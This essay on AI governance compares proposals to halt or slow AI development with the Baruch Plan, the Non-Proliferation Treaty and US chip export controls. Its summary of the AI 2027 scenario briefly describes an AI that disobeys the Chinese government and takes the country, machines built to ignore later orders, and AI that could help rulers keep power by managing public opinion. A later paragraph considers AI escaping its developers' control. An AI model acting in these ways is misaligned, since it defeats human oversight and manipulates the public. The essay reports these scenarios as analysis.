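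Inequality grows enormously at the same time. Everyone has enough, but people who already owned the right AI investments pull far ahead, and many billionaires become trillionaires. The merger has created a monopoly, and even the richest investors rank below the few people who control the AIs.

*AI 2027* leaves open whether the Oversight Committee then shares power or keeps it, and considers both outcomes plausible. Some members might prefer to share power, or might report a colleague's plot to Congress. If the committee were divided, the AIs would not all serve one side, and Congress could gradually take control. Other members might be ambitious, or afraid that a more open government would investigate crimes they had committed while gaining power. The AI could offer them a safe and bloodless way to keep power, perhaps by managing public opinion so well that elections no longer mattered.

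In their notes, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the committee to C. S. Lewis's "Conditioners", people who can shape all later generations as they please, but still expect the long-run outcome to be very good for most people by the standards of 2025. In the slowdown ending, the committee may yet give up its power, so Rodriguez and Cox slightly overstate the case when they write, introducing a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, that the story ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

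The authors prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not recommend this way of doing it. They think it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment and a good deal of luck, including "virtuous people winning power struggles". In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo called this supposedly good ending a "terrifying path".

### Sharing benefits and sharing control

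The table shows who holds what at different stages of the two scenarios.

| Scenario and stage | Income | Military means | Power to change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd, during the moratorium | Other governments get some useful technology; the AGI's owner keeps the rest | The government that owns the AGI | The same government |
| Herd, after the hand-over | Everyone lives very well | The new AI | The new AI |
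| *AI 2027*, end of 2028 | Growth soars and displaced workers get generous support | The American and Chinese armed forces, which both rely on AIs | The Oversight Committee for the American AI; nobody for the treaty |
| *AI 2027*, 2030 | Everyone has enough; AI investors have far more | AIs that answer to the committee | The committee, unless it has given way to Congress |

Income spreads much more widely than the other two. An executor shares benefits when it gives people money, medicine or the use of an AI, but decides alone whether to continue. It shares control when it needs the others' agreement to change the rules or turn the AI against them. A country that shares control can therefore refuse to be cut off, while one that only receives income can't.

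Suppose the executor pays a poor country $20 billion a year, and the country then opposes it in a dispute over fishing rights. If the payment is a gift, the executor can stop it the next day. If the AI will not change the payment without the country's approval, the money keeps coming. But the approval has to be technically necessary, because a seat on a board gives the country little protection if the executor's engineers can instruct the AI without asking the board.

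In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government has a treaty, an army and its own superintelligence, but it still loses the country because the AI does not obey it. The AI gets a much safer deal, since machines that ignore later orders protect its share of space. The Chinese people get elections and a better standard of living, but no comparable guarantee.

Normally, wealth brings some power, because a rich country can buy weapons or pay for research. During a moratorium, it is not allowed to buy or develop the technology that matters most. Control can bring wealth more easily, because a poor country with a real veto could block the executor's plans until it received a larger share of the income.

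The executor's reasons to be generous also weaken over time. Before the halt is complete, other governments can hide their AI projects or retaliate, so the executor has good reason to offer them a lot. Once its AGI has wrecked those projects and armed the executor, it no longer needs their cooperation. For the reasons given earlier, the executor's advantage would last as long as it kept enforcing the halt. This is a serious weakness in Herd's plan, in which the promise to share is meant to win other governments over "at least on paper". Those governments would be wise to demand some control before giving up their own projects.

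A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggested a technical way to share control. AI chips could require a regular supply of single-use digital certificates, which the members of a treaty would issue only if they all agreed. Chips that someone seized would soon stop working. Herd doubted that such a lock could withstand a government that physically held the chips. The commenter replied that designers could spread the lock throughout each chip, making it impractical to break on millions of them. Neither pointed to a working example. The scheme would also need to cover the executor's existing chips, or the executor could keep using those.

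Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since proposed their own plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the two countries would spend about a decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would divide power among more companies and countries. This addresses much of what Kokotajlo's team disliked about their earlier ending.

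Most of the world would still depend on other countries for its chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that all the important chip companies and factories are in the United States, China or their "client states". Under the plan, the two powers would order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and both would take part in the inspections. A third country would rely on two enforcers instead of one, which would help it if they disagreed but not if they worked together against it.

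The two powers may also struggle to agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the agreement as containment. Friedman's objection applies to any leader asked to share control, because the leader would have to give up the advantage that made others want an agreement. A leader can share income without giving up that advantage, which is probably why promises of income are more common in these scenarios.

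### Whether most people would be richer anyway

A defender of these settlements can reply that they would leave most people far richer than they are today, even if the division was very unequal. In *AI 2027*, economic growth speeds up about thirtyfold within a few years. At that rate, an economy that now doubles every twenty years would double about every eight months and be a hundred times larger in a little over four years. If everyone outside the ruling group received only 5% of that output, they would together have five times what the whole world produces now.

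Generosity on this scale would cost the rulers little, so they would not need to be especially kind to do it. It might also make the world safer. A commenter on Herd's post linked to a similar proposal, and Herd agreed that dividing a fast-growing economy fairly evenly would reduce the temptation to strike first. He thought this might keep the peace among a few owners of AGI, who could then jointly prevent anyone else from building one.

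The reply assumes that the growth happens. That growth requires an aligned AI that keeps working during the halt, so the reply supports a selective halt much better than a general one. The reply also takes life today as the baseline, but a settlement could make a poor country five times richer and still leave it worse off than a safe, competitive AI boom would have.

The reply also assumes the payments continue. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the rulers, or whoever replaces them, stop paying for good. Someone who is ten years old when the payments begin has about a 49% chance of still receiving them at eighty. If the risk is 3% a year, the chance falls to about 12%. A person whose payments stopped might not be able to return to a present-day standard of living, because AIs would by then have taken over most jobs.

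Rulers have usually had practical reasons to keep their people reasonably content, since they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the slowdown ending, the government gets nearly all its revenue from AI companies, and a dictator with loyal AIs would not need human soldiers or police. Recipients would then depend on the rulers' goodwill, or on rules that the rulers could not change alone.

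Finally, the reply assumes that people mainly want more goods. Even in *AI 2027*, the richest people buy the things that remain scarce, such as penthouses in Manhattan. Political influence is also scarce. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought discusses a future in which voters choose whoever offers the nicest "material sops". They accept this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Many people might knowingly choose that over poverty or a dangerous race. But if the same oligarchs controlled their information, voters would find it hard to tell whether the bargain was still a good one, and they could not change it if it wasn't.

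## Nuclear weapons from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have tried before to freeze a decisive technology while one country was far ahead. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to dispose of them if every other country accepted international control of atomic energy. The plan would have led to a general halt if every step had been carried out, but countries never agreed to it. Two decades later, after four more countries had tested bombs, governments negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT is a selective halt that lets five states keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire any. It rests mostly on consent.

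### The order of steps in the Baruch Plan

The American plan grew out of a report that a State Department committee completed in March 1946, with help from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) look to these negotiations for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They explain that the committee did not trust inspectors alone to stop countries from diverting uranium to bombs, so it proposed an international authority that would own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants over several countries so that no single state would hold all of them if the system broke down.

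Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made it stricter and left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), sets out the order of events but gives no dates for them. Countries would adopt a charter for the authority, which would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. Once the system was working and punishments for violators were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining knowledge.

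The order mattered because the arrangement could have collapsed at any point. The table shows roughly where a collapse would have left the two main rivals, and its last row gives the Soviet counter-proposal for comparison.

| Point of collapse | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step | Bombs, plants and know-how | A secret bomb project and uranium deposits that outsiders know little about |
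| After the uranium survey | The same, plus information about Soviet uranium | The same project, now easier to find and attack |
| After the authority takes over the plants | Bombs and know-how | No bombs and no independent supply of uranium |
| After American disarmament | Know-how and experienced engineers | Some shared knowledge, but no experience of making bombs |
| Three months into the Soviet plan | Plants and know-how, but no bombs | A secret project that nobody has inspected |

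Either country could also have seized the authority's plants on its own soil, and Baruch thought it might then have a bomb within twelve months. If the seizure came before the plan's last step, the United States would have been the only country with atomic bombs during those months.

Zaidi and Dafoe call this advantage a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process partway and lost little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained about it at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

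Baruch had a reasonable case for the order he chose. He argued that earlier treaties that merely renounced a weapon had failed, and that before a country gives up a winning weapon "it must have more than words to reassure it". American leaders also relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet Union's much larger army in Europe. If they had disarmed first and the Soviet government had then refused inspection, they could not have undone the mistake quickly.

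The plan also removed the UN Security Council's five permanent members' veto over punishments. All five would give up the same formal power, but the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, so the United States could expect to win votes there against the Soviet Union. Some American critics thought the argument over the veto was pointless because, if one country broke the treaty, the others could go to war regardless of the Security Council's rules.

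Baruch wanted the proposed international authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge and to be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives, so that it could recognise violations. This resembles the argument that whoever enforces an AI halt needs a capability that others lack, but Baruch would have given that capability to an international body instead of the leading country. The Soviet physicist D. V. Skobel'tsyn, who advised his country's delegation, thought such a body would probably be American in reality.

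### Gromyko's counter-proposal and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order of steps. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, countries would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely. The Security Council veto would remain. Gromyko argued that the secret of atomic energy could not belong to one country or group of countries indefinitely.

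The ban would have applied equally to everyone, but only the United States had stocks to destroy. The Soviet project could have continued in secret, because the plan included no strong international inspection. In August 1946, Gromyko defended this omission by saying that no inspection could guarantee peace, and that no country had the right to tell others to accept its plan or have no convention at all, according to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy Control*. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, sent a telegram calling the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and inspection the basic issue (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946).

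Each government had thus proposed that the other take the main risk first. Neither seems to have expected much from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe report that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. They report that the Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American programme. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

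At the end of December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the commission held it.) The majority mattered little because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US government history of the atomic bomb project, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

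The United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. The United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949, according to declassified government figures. The Soviet Union had none until it tested its first in August 1949, so the American lead in finished weapons grew each year until then.

### Why the two governments could not agree

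Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had so many obstacles that better diplomacy alone would not have saved them. One obstacle was that inspection exposed the weaker side to attack. American officials wanted to see enough of the Soviet Union to be sure it had no hidden bomb project, but inspectors who could find such a project could also give American bomber crews its location. Soviet leaders would probably have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a mortal threat.

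American overconfidence also made a bargain less attractive, because a government that expects to stay ahead for a decade has little reason to accept equality now. In 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Many policymakers ignored such warnings. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

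Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the two countries might have reached agreement more easily if they had been equal in both nuclear and conventional power, because they could then have made matching concessions. If so, a large lead gives a country something valuable to offer but also makes fair terms harder to find. A leader might offer to give up its advantage in small steps, for instance by destroying one bomb for every region that inspectors visited. Even then, the two sides would have had to agree on how much a region was worth, and the United States could still have built more bombs.

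*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of writing on AI and nuclear history, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed intended to cement American nuclear dominance. The order of steps in the plan supports that reading. However, Stalin apparently wanted his own bomb whatever the terms, so the plan's unfairness may have been a good reason to refuse it but not the decisive one.

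### Russell's case for threatening war

Some people proposed to impose control by force while the American monopoly lasted. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He argued that the Soviet Union would soon have atomic bombs, that the two powers would eventually fight, and that such a war would be far worse than either world war. He therefore wanted the United States to use its temporary advantage to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In a 1947 speech, he said he was inclined to think the Soviet government would give in.

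Historians dispute whether Russell supported only threatening the Soviet Union with war or also attacking it. Zaidi and Dafoe rely on an article by David Blitz, who writes that Russell wanted America to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. But they also quote a man who heard Russell speak and remembered him concluding that America should launch a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Russell wrote to *The Times* in 1948 that he had not urged immediate war, but had said that the democracies should be ready to use force if necessary and should make this clear to Moscow.

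His later statements make the question harder. In the 1950s he denied that he had ever supported a preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that he had favoured threatening one, and added that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. His defenders emphasise that he hoped for peaceful acceptance, but his critics can point to a private letter of 1948 in which he wrote that a war would be worthwhile even if it caused terrible destruction in Western Europe. A threat is different from an attack, but how different depends heavily on how likely Stalin was to yield, and the evidence from Soviet sources suggests that he wasn't very likely to.

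Zaidi and Dafoe mention others who held views like Russell's, including several American generals who favoured using force. They also mention a 1949 book by the military analyst George Eliot, which called for an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would bomb its atomic facilities. Eliot's proposal is the closest historical parallel to a pivotal act in which the leader destroys its rivals' hardware and keeps its own.

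The harm would have fallen very unevenly. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that a general war in the late 1940s would have killed millions of Soviet people, hundreds of thousands, if not millions, among America's allies, and only tens of thousands of American soldiers. The Soviet army would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They call these estimates crude and have no clear source for them. Still, the people who suffered most would plausibly have had little say in the decision.

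The United States could not easily have carried out the threat, because it had very few bombs, difficulty assembling and delivering them, and too little intelligence about where Soviet facilities were. Even with a nuclear monopoly, it could not reliably have stopped one determined rival, which fits Yudkowsky's view that forcible halts require an enormous advantage. Contrary to Russell's prediction, the two powers never fought a nuclear war, although they came close over Cuba in 1962. His argument didn't consider that they might deter each other for decades, but their survival doesn't show that the risk was small.

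### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty draws its line

Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Governments then settled for trying to stop the number of nuclear-armed countries from growing, a more modest aim than the Baruch Plan's. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify, and a country that first tested later can't gain the status.

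The treaty gives nuclear-weapon states and other countries different duties. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, acquire them or accept help in making them. They must also admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass their weapons to anyone or help other countries build them, but the treaty does not require them to accept the same inspections.

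Article IV is meant to compensate states that forgo nuclear weapons. It recognises every member's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep their other treaty commitments. Members that are able to must also help others develop it, with particular attention to poorer countries. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to achieve nuclear disarmament. In practice, this duty falls mainly on the states that have nuclear weapons.

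Compliance with Article II is much easier to check than compliance with Article VI. Inspectors can find undeclared uranium, but Article VI sets no deadline and no limit on warheads, and it has no inspectors of its own. A nuclear-weapon state can hold talks for decades and maintain that it is complying. The Baruch Plan also put American disarmament last, but it made disarmament a definite step that would follow once the control system was working.

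The other members had some leverage at first, because the treaty was to last 25 years unless they extended it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. They received a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but gave up their best opportunity to make the treaty's survival depend on progress toward disarmament. A member can still leave with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, but for most countries this would be a drastic way to protest.

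Article IV gives countries a share in the benefits of nuclear technology but not in control over it. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, countries that exported nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales of the equipment most useful for making bombs. Since the same equipment can enrich fuel for power stations, many developing countries thought the exporters were taking back part of what Article IV had promised. The exporters were right about the danger, but they also decided which benefits were safe to share.

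### India's charge of discrimination

India took part in the negotiations but refused to sign. Its diplomats had wanted a treaty that restrained existing arsenals as well as new ones. Jaswant Singh, who later became foreign minister, made this complaint most famously in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", a 1998 article published after India had tested several more bombs. He argued that if nuclear deterrence makes the established powers safer, as they evidently believe, they have no good reason to deny that it can do the same for India.

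The charge is correct as a description of the treaty, which divides countries by whether they had tested a bomb before a set date, not by their size, needs or behaviour. China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested its first bomb 26 months before the deadline. India, which had lost a war to China in 1962, had not tested one and would have had to join as a non-nuclear state. The treaty therefore offered India a worse bargain than it offered most countries. Members generally benefit when their neighbours promise not to build bombs, but India's most powerful neighbour already had them and could keep them.

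India also had an interest in the argument, because it wanted to keep its own nuclear options open. It later built an arsenal, which the treaty would have forbidden, and in 2008 the exporting countries agreed to let it buy civilian nuclear technology even though it had never joined. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s and joined as a non-nuclear state. In return, it received security assurances from Russia and others, which Russia later broke by invading. Ukraine had never had full control over the weapons, so it's unclear whether it could have used them as a deterrent. Still, other governments may conclude from the two cases that they are better off outside the treaty.

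Many countries inside the NPT share the complaint. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all members alike, as Gromyko's proposal would have done. It came into force in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and the treaty has so far removed no warheads. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable.

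### The 2026 conference and today's arsenals

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that a major reason was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

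Both had serious complaints. The IAEA's board had found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement, but the countries that attacked Iran's facilities were a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and a nuclear-armed state that has never joined it. Members that accept inspection can face military action over their conduct, while no outside power could safely use force to make the United States or Russia disarm. Even a treaty based on consent therefore leaves some members far more able than others to enforce their reading of the rules.

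Not all three failures can be blamed directly on slow disarmament. The 2015 conference failed over the proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences can't ignore regional disputes but should not focus on them. But disarmament was also a problem in 2026. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that before the talks failed, negotiators had deleted a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin negotiating a replacement for New START, which had limited their long-range weapons until it expired in February.

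Nine countries had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) in the latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States and Russia had almost 86% of them. About 9,745 warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and 4,012 were deployed on missiles and aircraft. China had about 620, up from around 600. The world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads.

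The largest arsenals have shrunk greatly since the mid-1980s, when the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Most of the reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. The cuts narrowed the gap in numbers between nuclear and non-nuclear states but did not change which countries were in each group. All nine nuclear-armed countries are now modernising their weapons.

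### Whether the freeze was worth its unfairness

Defenders of the NPT compare today's world with one in which many more countries have the bomb. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. The treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states, and the other four are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

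Even a modest reduction in proliferation could substantially lower the risk of nuclear war. Suppose each additional nuclear-armed country creates a 0.1% chance of nuclear war per year, a figure invented for illustration. Six more countries, the difference between nine and Kennedy's lower figure for 1975, would create a 26% chance of at least one such war over fifty years. If the treaty kept only two of those six from getting nuclear weapons, it would still have prevented a risk of almost 10%. Non-nuclear countries would have been among the victims, so many of them gained from the treaty despite its inequality. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued instead that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make countries more cautious and war less likely.

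Scholars disagree about how much the treaty has limited proliferation. Countries that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join, so the low rate of proliferation among members might reflect what they wanted anyway. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb. Nicholas Miller gives more weight to American sanctions, which since the 1970s have discouraged countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. Others emphasise American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, or argue that few leaders ever wanted a bomb.

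These explanations overlap. The United States could threaten sanctions more convincingly against a country that had broken a promise, and inspections made cheating easier to discover. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty. Kennedy's forecast is an unreliable baseline. He was warning of what might happen if negotiations failed, and many countries that could have built a bomb later decided it wasn't worth the expense or danger. The treaty probably explains part of the gap between his forecast and the present, but nobody can say with confidence how large a part.

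This evidence supports the claim that an unequal freeze can be better than none, but it gives less support to the claim that the freeze had to be as unequal as it was. The nuclear-weapon states might have accepted a timetable for reductions, or inspections of their own civilian plants, without the treaty collapsing. They would almost certainly not have accepted immediate disarmament. None of them has joined the ban treaty, and the Baruch Plan, which promised eventual equality, failed even though the most powerful state supported it.

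### Limits of the comparison with AI

Writers who propose AI treaties often use nuclear agreements as models, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) connects its example treaty to existing ones. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against expecting AI to follow the nuclear case closely. The nuclear negotiations of the 1940s are a single case, shaped by a recent world war and by the common knowledge that atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. There may be no comparable warning of an AI catastrophe while there is still time to negotiate.

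Nuclear weapons are also easier to monitor than AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), in discussing whether an AI agency could resemble the IAEA, describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific, unevenly distributed materials. Most advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which inspectors could perhaps count, but those chips also have ordinary business uses, and better algorithms can get more out of them. The NPT could use a test explosion as its dividing line, but no comparable event marks the point at which an AI becomes too powerful to allow.

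Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. An exemption like the one in the NPT might therefore protect particular firms and their shareholders as well as states. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* also finds no clear case in which great powers agreed to hold back a major military technology that they could not easily replace. The NPT did not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states, which could go on improving their weapons.

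The biggest difference for the distribution of power is that countries exempt from an AI halt would keep a more broadly useful technology than the nuclear powers did. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Nuclear weapons also don't contribute to medicine or manufacturing, so Japan and West Germany could renounce them and still become two of the richest countries in the world. A country that gave up advanced AI while others kept it might fall behind in income and science as well as military strength, and would fall further behind every year the exempt countries kept improving their systems.

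The exemption might not be safe even for those who held it. An American warhead in storage does not become more capable or pursue aims of its own, so the NPT could leave existing arsenals in place and still reduce the danger it addressed. But if any sufficiently advanced AI could escape its developers' control, a treaty that let the leaders continue would leave much of that danger in place, both for them and for everyone they had excluded.

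## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, while American companies have kept using the same chips to build larger AI systems. These controls are probably the closest real case to a selective halt, though only a partial one, because Chinese developers still have chips and still release new models. They are not a pivotal act, because they work through law, destroy nothing that China already owns, and do not end the danger that somebody will build an uncontrollable AI.

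The controls show that a state can hold back a rival without having a superior AI. The United States can do this because a few companies there and in allied countries dominate the supply of advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States also claims legal authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and Japan and the Netherlands have restricted exports of chipmaking machines too. The power to impose this halt came from already being an incumbent, so a small or poor country could not have done it.

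### How the restrictions grew

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, says they restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. At first, the ban covered only chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. In October 2023 the Bureau replaced the connection speed criterion with "performance density", roughly a chip's processing power for its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the Bureau also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries. In December 2024 the Bureau added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on and on more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's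 *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

Chinese companies could still get around the rules by using foreign data centres to rent chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign computing supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%.

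A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this renting. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to give Chinese companies access to computing power above a threshold, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do. The Bureau's legal authority for parts of the rule is unclear because Congress has not passed a bill that would have granted it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

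The same rule requires a licence for any advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. A Malaysian company therefore needs Washington's approval to import chips that an American company in Malaysia can import without a licence, provided that the supplier files monthly reports. The Bureau requires the licence because buyers might pass the chips on to China. That risk is real, but it also exists inside the United States. CBS News and a nonprofit research group found that Chinese companies owned at least two of Nvidia's major American partners. One of these partners had agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's latest chips to a small whisky importer in Taiwan.

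### Selling China the H200

The US government also loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. Under the resulting rule (Federal Register, 2026), officials judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of refusing them by default.

One of the conditions limits shipments of these chips to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The limit rises with American purchases, but so does the minimum American lead. If American customers bought 800,000 chips, Chinese customers could buy at most 400,000. If the Americans then bought another 800,000, the smallest permitted gap would grow from 400,000 to 800,000.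 The arrangement excludes the newer Blackwell chips.

Few of the chips had reached China by mid-2026. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that American officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but that the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Chinese companies pulled back after guidance from their government, which wanted them to use domestic chips and worried about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible in July.

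Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from the H200's chip family in China for the quarter ending 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping these chips but did not explain why. By then, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Some of the delay in China's access to computing power is therefore the Chinese government's own choice.

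### The AI Diffusion Rule and its three classes of country

The chip controls mostly concern China and other countries that the US government considers dangerous. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed AI chips for most of the world. The rule sorted countries into three classes, which *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compared to first class, coach and no ticket.

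The first class, the United States and 18 allies, faced almost no limits. The allies included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and ten members of the European Union. The third class, countries under American arms embargoes, could not buy advanced chips. According to Perkins Coie's list, it included China, Russia and Iran, but also Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan, poor countries that were never going to be rivals in AI. The second class was everyone else, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

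A country in the middle tier could import roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with America's. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs did not count towards the limit, and a company that met strict security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 over two years. Trusted companies from the top tier could also build large data centres in middle-tier countries.

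In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House is open about its aim of staying ahead. It says it is essential that "the world’s AI runs on American rails", and that the terms for trusted companies would expand American and allied leadership while keeping the most advanced training "at home". It also gives safety reasons, such as keeping powerful AI away from people who would use it for weapons of mass destruction or mass surveillance. CSIS explains the middle class of countries by the risk of smuggling. AI companies build where electricity is cheap and governments offer incentives, and every new foreign site gives China another chance to obtain the chips.

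The European Commission complained that the rule limited some member states and argued that selling chips freely to the whole EU was in America's own interest. Poland and Israel also raised concerns, according to the blog Galactik Views. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2025) pointed out that the rule restricted 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, and questioned why Israel and Switzerland were not in the first class. These countries are rich or fairly rich and have good relations with Washington. Poorer countries under the same restrictions had less chance of being heard.

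In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the earlier one, but the new licences for Malaysia and four other countries apply a similar idea to far fewer countries.

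### One country's quota beside one American data centre

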